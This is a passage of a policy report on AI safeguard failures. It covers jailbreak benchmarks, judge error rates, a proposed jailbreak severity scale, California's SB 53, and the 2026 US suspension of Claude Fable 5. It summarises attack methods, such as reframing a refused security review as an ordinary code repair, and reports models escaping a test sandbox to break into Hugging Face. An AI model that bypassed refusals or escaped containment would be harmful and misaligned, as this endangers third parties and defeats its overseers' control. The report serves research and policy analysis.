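FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, instead estimates the price of breaking a model. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks of known attacks, mostly from public sources. They combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced tester built another 500. In July 2026 they published results for four companies' flagship models. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on at least 75 per cent of the 72 harmful requests in any one of five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

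| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-built attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend. More than three-quarters of the expert-built attacks were universal against Grok 4.5, while none were universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

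A model that scores zero in this table may still have universal jailbreaks. The building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations. If 100,000 of them worked, a random sample of 1,000 would have about a 37 per cent chance of missing them all (0.999^1000). Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to a model's answers, including the technique AISI announced in February. Their zeros are therefore compatible with AISI's finding that every system it tested could be broken. FAR.AI's own announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the results as a floor, not a certificate of safety.

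If anything, the counts for the two weaker models are probably too low. Another language model judged whether each attack had worked. People who checked 600 of its decisions found that it had missed 23.6 per cent of the successful attacks and wrongly counted only 2.3 per cent of the failed ones as successes. Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were scientifically accurate, so the leaderboard measures how readily a model answers harmful requests, whether or not its answers are correct.

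An overall score can also hide important changes in individual subjects. Expert-built attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks on biology against Grok 4.3 but none against the newer Grok 4.5. In the other four subjects, Grok 4.5 did the same or worse. A regulator worried about pandemics and one worried about hacking could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same update.

These results go out of date quickly. Timm and colleagues began testing in the last days of June, and by mid-July they had to test newer flagship models from three of the four companies. The annual audits that Illinois will require could easily describe models that most customers have stopped using.

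### The MLCommons benchmark

FAR.AI's tests cover weapons and hacking, but people also ask chatbots about self-harm, violent crime and other people's private lives. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) covers more of these subjects. MLCommons is a consortium of companies and universities that develops standard tests for AI. Its benchmark tests eight open-weight models from developers including Google, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

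The researchers chose 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 subjects. They gave the models each request as written, then again after rewriting it with known attacks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08 per cent to 18.65 per cent. The researchers call this difference of 7.57 percentage points the resilience gap.

The subjects that looked safest under plain requests got much worse under attack. Violent crime had the lowest rate of unsafe answers when the researchers asked plainly, at 1.56 per cent, but the rate rose to 16.67 per cent under attack. The rate for weapons of mass harm rose from 3.65 to 17.85 per cent. Sexual content started highest, at 20.31 per cent, and fell slightly under attack. A company that tested only plain requests would conclude that its model was about 13 times safer on violent crime than on sexual content, even though there was almost no difference under attack.

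Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. They may have recognised the attacks or failed to understand the rewritten requests. If they failed to understand, a more capable successor could be less safe. The automated judge may also have failed to understand some of their answers. The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points, but three models are too few to say much about small models in general.

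The biggest problem is the judge, which missed 16.4 per cent of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9 per cent of the safe ones when Maple and colleagues compared its decisions with human ones. Those error rates cannot hold across the whole benchmark, because a judge with them would report at least 37.9 per cent of all answers as unsafe, however many were actually unsafe, and this one reported 18.65 per cent. The answers that people checked were probably harder to judge than the rest, so nobody can use the known error rates to correct the 18.65 per cent figure.

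Maple and colleagues accept that the percentages are imprecise but think the judge is stable enough for comparing models. They have also held back each model's results by subject until they can give a margin of error. That seems right, because a figure like "18 per cent unsafe on weapons" could easily end up in a lawsuit or a newspaper.

The choice of requests also affects the results. The researchers kept only requests that had drawn unsafe answers from at least two of 12 models in an earlier screening, then favoured those that most models had handled safely. This is a sensible way to find requests on which an attack could make a difference, but it means that 11.08 per cent does not measure how often these models fail on harmful requests in general, let alone in everyday conversation.

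### Ordinary changes in use

A safeguard can also fail when the situation changes and the model does not adjust. Suppose an AI agent has learned not to interfere with a company's file server. If ransomware starts encrypting the files, leaving the server alone becomes dangerous.

Choi and Kwon (2026), in *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, tested 12 models on 351 multiple-choice safety questions. They asked each question twice, the second time with a short update that made the originally correct answer harmful. When a model had chosen correctly the first time, it repeated that answer after the update in 32.4 per cent of cases on average, compared with 15.1 per cent on similar pairs of common-sense questions. All 12 models did worse on the safety questions, which suggests that something about safety training, and not just poor reading comprehension, keeps them from changing their answers.

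Ordinary test scores did not predict this. On questions about allocating limited resources, every model scored above 90 per cent before the update. Afterwards, the models still gave many of the answers that had been correct but were now harmful, from 13.7 per cent of them for Qwen3-32B to 90 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers also had another language model classify 121 written explanations of wrong choices, from 11 models, and checked a sample by hand. By its count, every explanation from ten of the models mentioned the update, so those models had evidently processed it but did not apply it.

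Choi and Kwon wrote 24 scenarios in which an agent's usual action would be catastrophic. Standard filters that check only the proposed action caught none of them, while a checker that also used the state of the system caught all 24. The set is small and handmade, but the reason the filters failed is clear enough, because "leave the server alone" looks harmless to a filter that has no information about a ransomware attack.

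Models should not simply be made more flexible. A developer that trains its model to make more exceptions may do better on this test and worse on FAR.AI's. Some of the models in the study rejected the update as a possible trick, which is sometimes the right response outside a test, because an attacker can invent an emergency. PocketOS lost its database to an agent that broke a rule.

In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of adding a system prompt, as nearly every deployer does. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions for how a model should behave, for example as a cheerful shop assistant. The researchers prepared attacks against seven open models in their default state, then reused the attacks unchanged after giving the models one of five personality descriptions, none of which mentioned safety.

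In the most extreme case, telling Llama-2-7B to be conscientious raised the success rate of one type of attack from 2 per cent to 58 per cent on a set of 50 harmful requests. A personality can also lower the success rate, and one of them reduced that of a different attack on Llama-3.1-8B from 54 per cent to 2 per cent. Everyday roles that users had shared online also raised or lowered the success rate on another model. Telling it to act as a philosophy tutor raised the rate by 50 percentage points, while telling it to act as a performance engineer lowered it by 10.

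Park and colleagues also report that at least one personality made the attack more successful in 18 of 21 combinations of model and attack. Chance alone would produce about 17 or 18 such combinations, because even if the six settings were interchangeable, the default would have the highest success rate only about one time in six. The size of the largest changes is much better evidence that personality affects an attack's success. Without an attack, none of the personalities led to a harmful answer, which is reassuring.

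The researchers suggest reporting how much a model's results vary as well as how high they are. Their measure is

*S* = 1 − 2 × *σ*

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the attack's success rate across the six settings. Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B look almost the same in their default state, with attacks succeeding 88 and 90 per cent of the time. But the first scores 0.88 for stability and the second only 0.62, because its success rate drops as low as 38 per cent in one setting. A high score is not necessarily good news. Vicuna-7B scores 0.98 because the attack works at least 94 per cent of the time whatever the setting.

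The seven models are small and some date from 2023, so the size of these effects may not carry over to current commercial systems, but the liability problem probably does. A developer tests a model under its own instructions, and a deployer then writes different ones without knowing that they might affect safety. If the safeguard fails, both can truthfully say they saw no warning. The obvious remedy is to test the finished product as well as the model inside it.

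### When the judge gets it wrong

Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) show in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* how badly an automated score can mislead. They made 225 attacks on each of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and each model judged the other's answers. One researcher then read every answer marked as a successful attack and counted only those that gave specific, usable help with causing harm.

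| | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks the automated judge counted as successful | 137 (60.9%) | 90 (40.0%) |
| Attacks that produced actionable harm, on human review | 103 (45.8%) | 0 (0%) |

The automated judge had often counted Claude's neatly organised refusals as cooperation. Claude looks about two-thirds as easy to break as GPT-4o on the automated figures, but the human figures show that the attacks got nothing dangerous out of it. A public body that used the automated figures to exclude any model with a jailbreak rate above 30 per cent would have rejected both models and missed this difference between them.

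Correcting every score by the same average error rate would not have fixed this. About three-quarters of the successes the judge recorded against GPT-4o were real, but none of those against Claude were. The correction would still have made Claude look dangerous, and it would have made GPT-4o look safer than it was.

The human review has weaknesses. One person read the answers once and kept no record of individual decisions, so nobody can check how consistent they were. The reviewer also did not read the answers the judge had marked as failures, some of which may have been harmful. To test the result, Riegler and colleagues ran three other automated graders with a published scoring guide. Two graded every answer and rated 42.7 and 44.0 per cent of GPT-4o's as harmful, close to the human figure, and 11.6 and 4.9 per cent of Claude's. The third refused to grade 51 answers but ranked the two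 models the same way. The large gap between the models therefore looks real, but Claude's zero in the human review depends on what the reviewer counted as harmful.

The attacks covered only three tasks, and newer models had replaced both targets by mid-2026, so the study doesn't show which company's model is safer today. It is still useful because it shows that the number of successful jailbreaks can be a poor measure of how much dangerous help a model gives. This matters particularly in the European Union, where officials still have to decide what the AI Act means by "robust" and might be tempted to use an automated score.

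A second experiment shows that people can also credit the wrong component for a test result. Riegler and colleagues planted nine security flaws in a small program and built a system around a very small language model to look for them. The full system found all nine. When they removed the conventional tools and other hand-built parts, the model pointed to two of the flawed lines and could not trigger any of the flaws. Somebody who saw only the first result might have called for restrictions on the model, although the system's success depended almost entirely on its other parts.

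### Scoring a bypass by what it adds

A jailbreak that gets a model to repeat a chemistry textbook is less serious than one that gives an attacker something new. In mid-2026, after the US government had briefly suspended foreign access to Claude Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak, Anthropic proposed a way to measure the difference. Its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Quartz (2026) reported that Amazon, Microsoft and Google were helping to develop the scale.

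An assessor scores a jailbreak on four criteria: how much it adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could find it. The sum of the scores gives a provisional level, which the assessor can raise but not lower. If the jailbreak adds nothing to publicly available tools, the assessor stops there and gives it a 0, even if it embarrasses the developer.

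Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in very widely used software that became public in December 2021. If someone had used a jailbreak to make a model find the flaw just before then, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today the same jailbreak would score 0, even though the model's answer would be the same, because every security scanner now detects Log4Shell.

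This is a clear improvement on counting jailbreaks, and it would have revealed the mistake in the Claude Sonnet 4 figures, since a refusal adds nothing to anyone's abilities. But the comparison with public tools is a problem when those tools include other companies' models. If an attacker can get the same help from a badly protected rival model for $58, a jailbreak of a well-protected model adds very little. Every developer with a weak safeguard could point to the others, and no jailbreak would count as serious. Courts have faced a similar problem when two people start separate fires that merge and destroy a house that either fire would have burned down alone. American courts generally hold both people liable. An assessor could follow the same principle by leaving other models' safeguard failures out of the comparison.

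The scale also covers only hacking. It would be hard to extend to the kind of harm Megan Garcia alleged, which did not depend on the chatbot giving her son information he could not have found elsewhere.

FAR.AI's chief executive, Gleave, writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that developers listen to reports of jailbreaks but dispute how severe they are, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards, and don't promise to act on any particular finding. A shared severity scale would at least give developers and the people reporting jailbreaks a definite basis for discussing severity. It would be more credible if someone other than the developer had the final say on the scores.

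### What one reported bypass can show

If a researcher accurately reports that a leading model answered a dangerous request it should have refused, the report shows that the safeguard failed at least once, on that request and with those settings. By itself, this is weak evidence that the developer was careless.

How the researcher broke the model is much better evidence of whether its developer was careless than the fact that it was broken. In an invented example, half of all developers are careless and experts can eventually break every model. Learning that someone has broken a particular model then leaves the chance that its developer was careless at 50 per cent. But if 80 per cent of careless developers' models and only 10 per cent of careful developers' models fail within half an hour to publicly known attacks, such a failure raises the chance to 89 per cent. AISI's and FAR.AI's results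 suggest that real differences between companies are large enough for this reasoning to work.

A regulator should investigate a credible report of a successful attack. It could have independent testers repeat the attack on many requests, with the instructions that deployers actually use, and have qualified people assess the answers. It should also find out what the attacker could have done without the model. If the answers might help somebody kill thousands of people, restricting access during the investigation may be reasonable, since losing a few days' business would do far less harm. For most other failures, the regulator can wait for the results.

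A court would consider what the developer could have prevented. In 1932, a tugboat owner was held liable for not carrying radios, even though few competitors carried them. A developer whose model fails to block attacks that two competitors already block is in a worse position than the tugboat owner was, and FAR.AI's leaderboard could become useful evidence of what competitors block. The claimant would still have to connect the weakness to the injury. If dangerous medical advice caused the injury, showing that the model is easy to jailbreak for help with explosives may not be enough, because its safeguards against such advice may have been good.

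An insurer has the hardest job, because it needs to know how often claims will arise and how large they will be. Suppose a business's chatbot has 10 million conversations a year, and attacks on it succeed 20 per cent of the time. If one conversation in 100,000 is an attack, there will be 20 successful attacks a year. If one in 1,000 is, there will be 2,000. None of these studies measures how common attacks are or what an average success costs, so an insurer that knew the exact success rate would still have to guess at the premium. It also can't assume that claims will be independent of each other, as it can with house fires. A universal jailbreak works on every copy of a model that has the same safeguards, so an insurer that covers 500 businesses using that model could receive claims from many of them in the same week.

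## What regulators could see, and how they acted

To deal with a weak safeguard, an official needs the technical skill to judge a company's claims, information about what went wrong, and powers proportionate to the danger. An official who lacks the skill can't tell a serious jailbreak from a trivial one. Without information, even a skilled official may learn of a failure from the news. If the only available power is to shut a model down, the official must either do that or do nothing.

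### What financial regulators can assess

Banks and insurers use AI heavily, and their supervisors already inspect them, so financial regulators should be better placed than most to notice weak safeguards. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, includes a survey of 130 central banks and other financial authorities, carried out between October 2025 and January 2026. Seventy per cent of them named unreliable AI output as a leading risk, but far fewer collected data that would show how serious the risk was.

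| Subject | Authorities collecting data now | Authorities with no plans to do so within two years |
|---|---|---|
| How far firms have adopted AI | 24% | 43% |
| Dependence on outside AI suppliers | 18% | 45% |
| Model risk, data quality and governance | 16% | 43% |
| AI-related cyber risks and defences | 13% | 44% |
| AI-driven fraud and disinformation | 9% | 50% |
| Discrimination and systemic bias | 5% | 59% |

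Dependence on suppliers matters more when safeguards are fragile. In the same research, 76 per cent of financial firms said they used OpenAI's models, so a single jailbreak could affect many banks at once. Most supervisors lack the data to identify those banks. They seem to know they are badly equipped, since 79 per cent wanted authorities to invest in supervisory tools, skills and test environments.

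The survey has clear limits. Authorities chose whether to take part and reported on their own practices, and those most interested in AI were probably the most likely to reply. Only two respondents operated in North America, so the results provide almost no evidence about the United States. An authority that collects no industry-wide data may still learn a lot by inspecting individual banks.

Fernández, Charnay and colleagues, writing for S&P Global, report on a separate survey that covered skill more directly. In December 2025, 54 per cent of 148 financial supervisors said they were not sufficiently able to assess or oversee AI tools and models, and 56 per cent reported limited capacity to supervise new technology in general. These are also self-assessments, and a supervisor who has tried to test a language model may be more pessimistic than one who never has. Digital Transformation Solutions,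 which helped run the survey and write the article, owns a technology platform for governments and so has some commercial interest in the finding, though the supervisors themselves have little obvious reason to exaggerate their weakness.

Fernández and colleagues also warn that supervisors who are slow to adopt AI themselves may struggle to assess it. That seems less important, because a bank supervisor can use a chatbot to summarise documents every day without learning how to test one, and can be good at testing chatbots without using one to write reports.

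The lack of skill affects who is held responsible for a failure. In the Cambridge survey, 38 per cent of regulators would place primary responsibility for AI on the regulated financial firm, but only 18 per cent of the firms and 16 per cent of AI suppliers agreed. Reuters' *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* quotes the Cambridge researchers as saying that holding the regulated firm primarily responsible becomes harder when outside suppliers run increasingly autonomous systems. A supervisor can still hold the bank responsible, but if neither can assess the model, the supervisor will struggle to say what the bank should have done differently.

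Some government testers are far more skilled. When Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model on 9 June 2026, the head of the red team at the UK's AISI said his staff had found a partial jailbreak within a few hours of getting access. After two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The US equivalent, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tested the model's safeguards.

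These specialists are few, and they concentrate on the most capable models and the most dangerous uses. A bank supervisor can't learn from AISI's work on hacking whether a mortgage chatbot misstates the loan's fees. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, describes CAISI as underfunded and understaffed. CAISI's predecessor had a budget of $10 million for the 2024 fiscal year, while Amazon's investment in Anthropic alone came to $4 billion.

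### California's SB 53

Even skilled testers need to be told about failures inside companies. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, was the first American law to require developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

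California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The table compares them with the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face.

| Kind of incident | Does the Hugging Face attack fit? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights (its numerical settings), or their alteration or theft, leading to death or injury | No, because nobody reported an injury |
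| Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | No, because nobody reported harm on that scale |
| Loss of control of a model, causing death or injury | No, because nobody reported an injury, although OpenAI had arguably lost control |
| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Debatable |

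California's AI law exempts deception from reporting only when it occurs during an evaluation designed to bring out deception. OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking, so if the models had deceived the company to get around its controls, the test setting would not have excused it from reporting the deception. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exemption too broadly when it says the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

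OpenAI has a better argument that the models' conduct was not "deceptive". They left their sandbox by exploiting a software flaw and then moved from machine to machine, which does not necessarily involve deceiving anyone. A court could read the word more broadly, especially if the models had hidden what they were doing, but it would also have to find a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Under the wording of the law, OpenAI probably did not have to report the attack.

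The gap exists mainly because SB 53's reporting rules require injury or enormous damage. The Act lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight among the kinds of conduct that can create a catastrophic risk, so legislators had this danger in mind. But an attack that causes $900 million in damage and injures nobody could still go unreported. The Act is also inconsistent about the theft of model weights, which counts as a critical safety incident in the whistleblower chapter if it damages property, but in the reporting chapter only if it causes death or injury.

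A company that is hacked can have stronger reporting duties than the company whose models caused the breach. Every US state requires businesses to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal information. If the attack had exposed such information, Hugging Face would have had to tell the people affected, even though SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to tell anyone.

In this case the authorities found out. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July, and OpenAI later said publicly that its models were responsible. KQED reported that an OpenAI spokesperson had told Bloomberg the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities. The gap did not stop California from suing OpenAI in November. The bigger danger is an escape that only the developer notices, because the developer could then decide whether to tell anyone else.

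SB 53 also requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. These are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. Officials could learn from these summaries that sandboxes are weak, but the summaries contain developers' own views of the risks rather than a record of each failure. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but the public will get an anonymised yearly summary starting in January 2027.

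Smaller developers that train a sufficiently large model have the same duty to report incidents as larger developers, but the Act's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies only to the larger ones. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told KQED that he still considers it strong but does not regard the work as finished. An earlier bill of his was vetoed, and he said he had worked with the governor on one that the governor would sign.

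### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of not following its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The model was the first that OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said the framework therefore required extra safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

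OpenAI denied breaking the law, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. The company said it needed the extra safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the relevant documents did not look ambiguous to him.

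To settle this dispute, an official would have to interpret a document that OpenAI wrote and then decide how independently the model could work. OpenAI had assessed that independence using indirect tests and its staff's judgement, and said it had no definitive way to measure it. The state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

A company has an incentive to write a vague framework because it is hard to prove that a company broke a vague promise. SB 53 limits this by prohibiting materially misleading statements and requiring large developers to publish and justify any material change to the framework within 30 days. The law would help more if it required a developer to resolve any doubt about what its framework means before releasing a model, or to follow the stricter reading until it did.

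### Learning from medicine and transport

In 1937 more than 100 Americans died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine its maker had not tested for safety. Congress responded by requiring drug companies to provide evidence of safety before selling a drug. Later laws made them report harmful reactions after a drug was on sale, because trials miss some dangers that appear only when millions of people take it.

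Gailmard and colleagues, at Stanford University, propose a similar system for AI. Major developers would have to report a short list of severe events, such as safety-critical failures and security breaches. Businesses, users and others could report less serious problems voluntarily. The reports would go through existing agencies where possible, so the US medicines regulator would receive reports about faulty AI medical devices, and aviation authorities would receive reports about failures in aircraft.

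The proposal would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack, because a security breach could qualify even if nobody was hurt. It could also reveal patterns that no single company can see. If doctors in ten cities each treated one patient who had followed the same bad chatbot advice, none of them would know about the other cases, but an agency receiving all ten reports could investigate. SB 53 was not meant to catch this kind of harm.

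Aviation offers a model for learning from near misses. American pilots can report safety problems to a confidential system that NASA runs for the aviation regulator, and reporting can protect them from losing their flying certificates. Pilots and AI companies both have a reason to keep quiet if they expect punishment for every mistake they admit. Gailmard and colleagues suggest protecting companies that report promptly from punishment, unless they were wilfully negligent or committed misconduct.

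That protection could hurt victims if it also blocked lawsuits. Legislators could avoid this by reducing government penalties for companies that report promptly, without limiting people's claims for compensation. Some companies would still hesitate, for fear that a report might help a claimant. Making it mandatory to report a list of severe events would partly address this, because staying silent about them would be illegal.

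The number of reports is also a poor measure of danger. A chatbot that produces ten reports from 1 million conversations has ten times the reporting rate of one that produces 100 from 100 million. Gailmard and colleagues accept that officials would need usage figures to interpret the reports. Officials would also have to allow for failures that nobody recognises. A patient who collapses usually knows something is wrong, but someone who receives subtly false legal advice may not find out for years.

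Mandatory reporting should start with a narrow list of incidents, as the Stanford researchers recommend, because trivial reports could easily overwhelm an agency with few experts. SB 53's list is narrow too, but it selects incidents mostly by how much harm they did. A better list would include any escape from a sandbox into an outside company's systems, even if it did little damage. Such escapes should be rare enough for officials to investigate each one, and a model that did little harm the first time might do much more the next.

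### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 American officials used a very strong power in response to a reported safeguard failure that had done no known harm. Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had filters that sent suspicious requests about hacking to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to trusted organisations for defensive security work. Anthropic had good reason to be cautious. Riegler and colleagues recount that an earlier preview of Mythos was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

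Anthropic says it had worked with the US government, AISI and private testers, who spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. A source close to the company says in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned release and that the government had not objected.

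On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon warned administration officials that its researchers had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon's researchers had given Fable 5 flawed software. The model refused to review the code for security problems but helped when they presented the job as an ordinary repair. To repair the flaws it had to find them, and an attacker could use that information. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

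At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday, Anthropic received a directive suspending access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone that evening. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, describes this as the government's first use of export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

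The two sides gave different accounts of the hours before the order. White House adviser David Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. According to Tom's Hardware, the government then acted "reluctantly" and would lift the order once Anthropic fixed the flaw. Other officials said they spent hours trying to persuade the company and that the order was a last resort.

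A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the government gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had not previously warned it of a national security threat. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the concern and officials had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. The company called the order a misunderstanding.

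These accounts agree that officials wanted Anthropic to withdraw the model and that Amodei argued the bypass was too narrow to justify it. They differ on how much warning and explanation Anthropic received. Officials told Axios that talks began early on Friday, while the company's source described a call at 1 pm that set the 90-minute deadline. Both could be true if the earlier talks did not mention a threat to national security. Most of the people describing these conversations were unnamed and had an interest in defending their side, so it's hard for outsiders to resolve the question.

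Over the next two and a half weeks, Anthropic trained a new filter with the government's help. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the filter blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also interrupts more harmless programming work. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day.

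Riegler and colleagues write that the release came with conditions about detecting security risks, working on standards and reporting malicious activity. Anthropic said it would give government testers earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. These promises would give officials more of the skill and information they needed on 12 June, though only from one company.

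### Did officials overreact?

There is a strong case that officials misjudged the bypass. Anthropic says that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities when given the same task. It also says that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an exploit. If so, a criminal who lost access to Fable 5 could have used another model, and the bypass would then score 0 on the severity scale that Anthropic later proposed.

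Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She argued that defenders need AI to find and repair flaws, and that the problem "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model less useful to them. *Fix this code* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Moussouris was partly wrong, since Anthropic blocked the technique, but the extra false alarms suggest she was right that a fix would make the model less useful to defenders.

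The order was also poorly matched to the danger. Export controls apply to foreigners, but an American criminal could have used the bypass too. If the company had been able to tell foreign users from American ones, the directive would have kept out an Anthropic engineer with a foreign passport and left that criminal with access. It also covered Mythos 5, although Amazon had bypassed the safeguards on Fable 5 and only trusted organisations had Mythos 5. Some of the people who lost access were using it to protect other people's systems.

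Politics may also have played a part. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. An unnamed source told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" about the release, and Kahn cites another Axios report that the administration regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat". Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. None of this proves that politics caused the order, but such suspicions are easier to dismiss when a government publishes its reasons.

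What officials knew on 12 June helps to justify their actions. Amazon had technical expertise and a large financial stake in Anthropic's success, so its warning deserved attention. Three days earlier, AISI's team had publicly reported "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, and its findings were arguably more worrying than Amazon's. According to a Semafor report that Nolan cites, the government also suspected that a group linked to China had already used Amazon's technique, though it is unclear what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this suspicion with the company.

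Anthropic itself had argued that the first version of Mythos was too dangerous for general release. The security researcher Peter Girnus wrote that if a company describes its product "as a munition in every press release", a government will eventually believe it (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Anthropic replied that the bypass was harmless, and it may have been right, but on that Friday officials had only the company's word for it, and the company had a lot to lose.

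The argument that other models could do the same is a good reason to doubt that suspending Fable 5 would make anyone much safer. But, as with the severity scale, a competitor's weak safeguard shouldn't excuse a developer's own. SB 53 avoids this problem by not counting a model's dangerous information as already public if it is otherwise available only from other AI models.

An invented example shows how both sides could be partly right. Suppose that on 12 June the bypass had a 1-in-50 chance of opening up the model's full hacking abilities, which would cause $500 million of damage a day. The expected loss from leaving the model on would be $10 million a day. If a shutdown cost customers $5 million a day, officials should have ordered one. If two days of tests then cut the chance to 1 in 1,000, the expected loss would fall to $500,000 a day, and officials should have switched the model back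 on.

Officials could reasonably have asked for a short pause while CAISI tested Amazon's attack on Fable 5 and several other models. An 18-day suspension is much harder to justify on the evidence now public, especially if CAISI thought the original safeguards were strong. But much of that evidence, including the account of CAISI's opinion, comes from Anthropic. A suspension of that length would be easier to defend if Amazon's report contained something worse than Anthropic and Moussouris describe, or if the government had good evidence of Chinese use.

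Amodei's decision not to pause voluntarily was also questionable. A two-day pause would have lost Anthropic some money and embarrassed it somewhat, but it might have avoided the order, and the company's own tests could have supported its case by Monday. However, a developer that withdraws a model whenever somebody reports a narrow bypass would rarely have one on sale.

Riegler and colleagues see the episode mainly as a failure of measurement, because there was no agreed way to measure how much the bypass added to what attackers could already do. A shared scale would have helped, but the officials also needed a better procedure. A provisional order under the proposed FRONTIER Act could last longer than this suspension did, but the developer could challenge it at a quick hearing. Anthropic says it supports giving the government power to block unsafe models through this kind of transparent legal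 process.

Officials have since suggested that they expect to review similar models before release. One told Axios that any model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the administration, and another person called the result a "de-facto licensing regime". When the controls ended, commerce secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The government hasn't published a test for approval, so developers can't easily prepare for the process.

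Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a research group, warned that the order could also discourage AI companies from being open with officials about their models. A developer that finds a jailbreak in its own model now has to consider that reporting it might lead to a worldwide shutdown within a day. Clear limits on the government's power would make such a shutdown less likely and give companies less reason to withhold what they find.

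## What AI companies and their business customers knew

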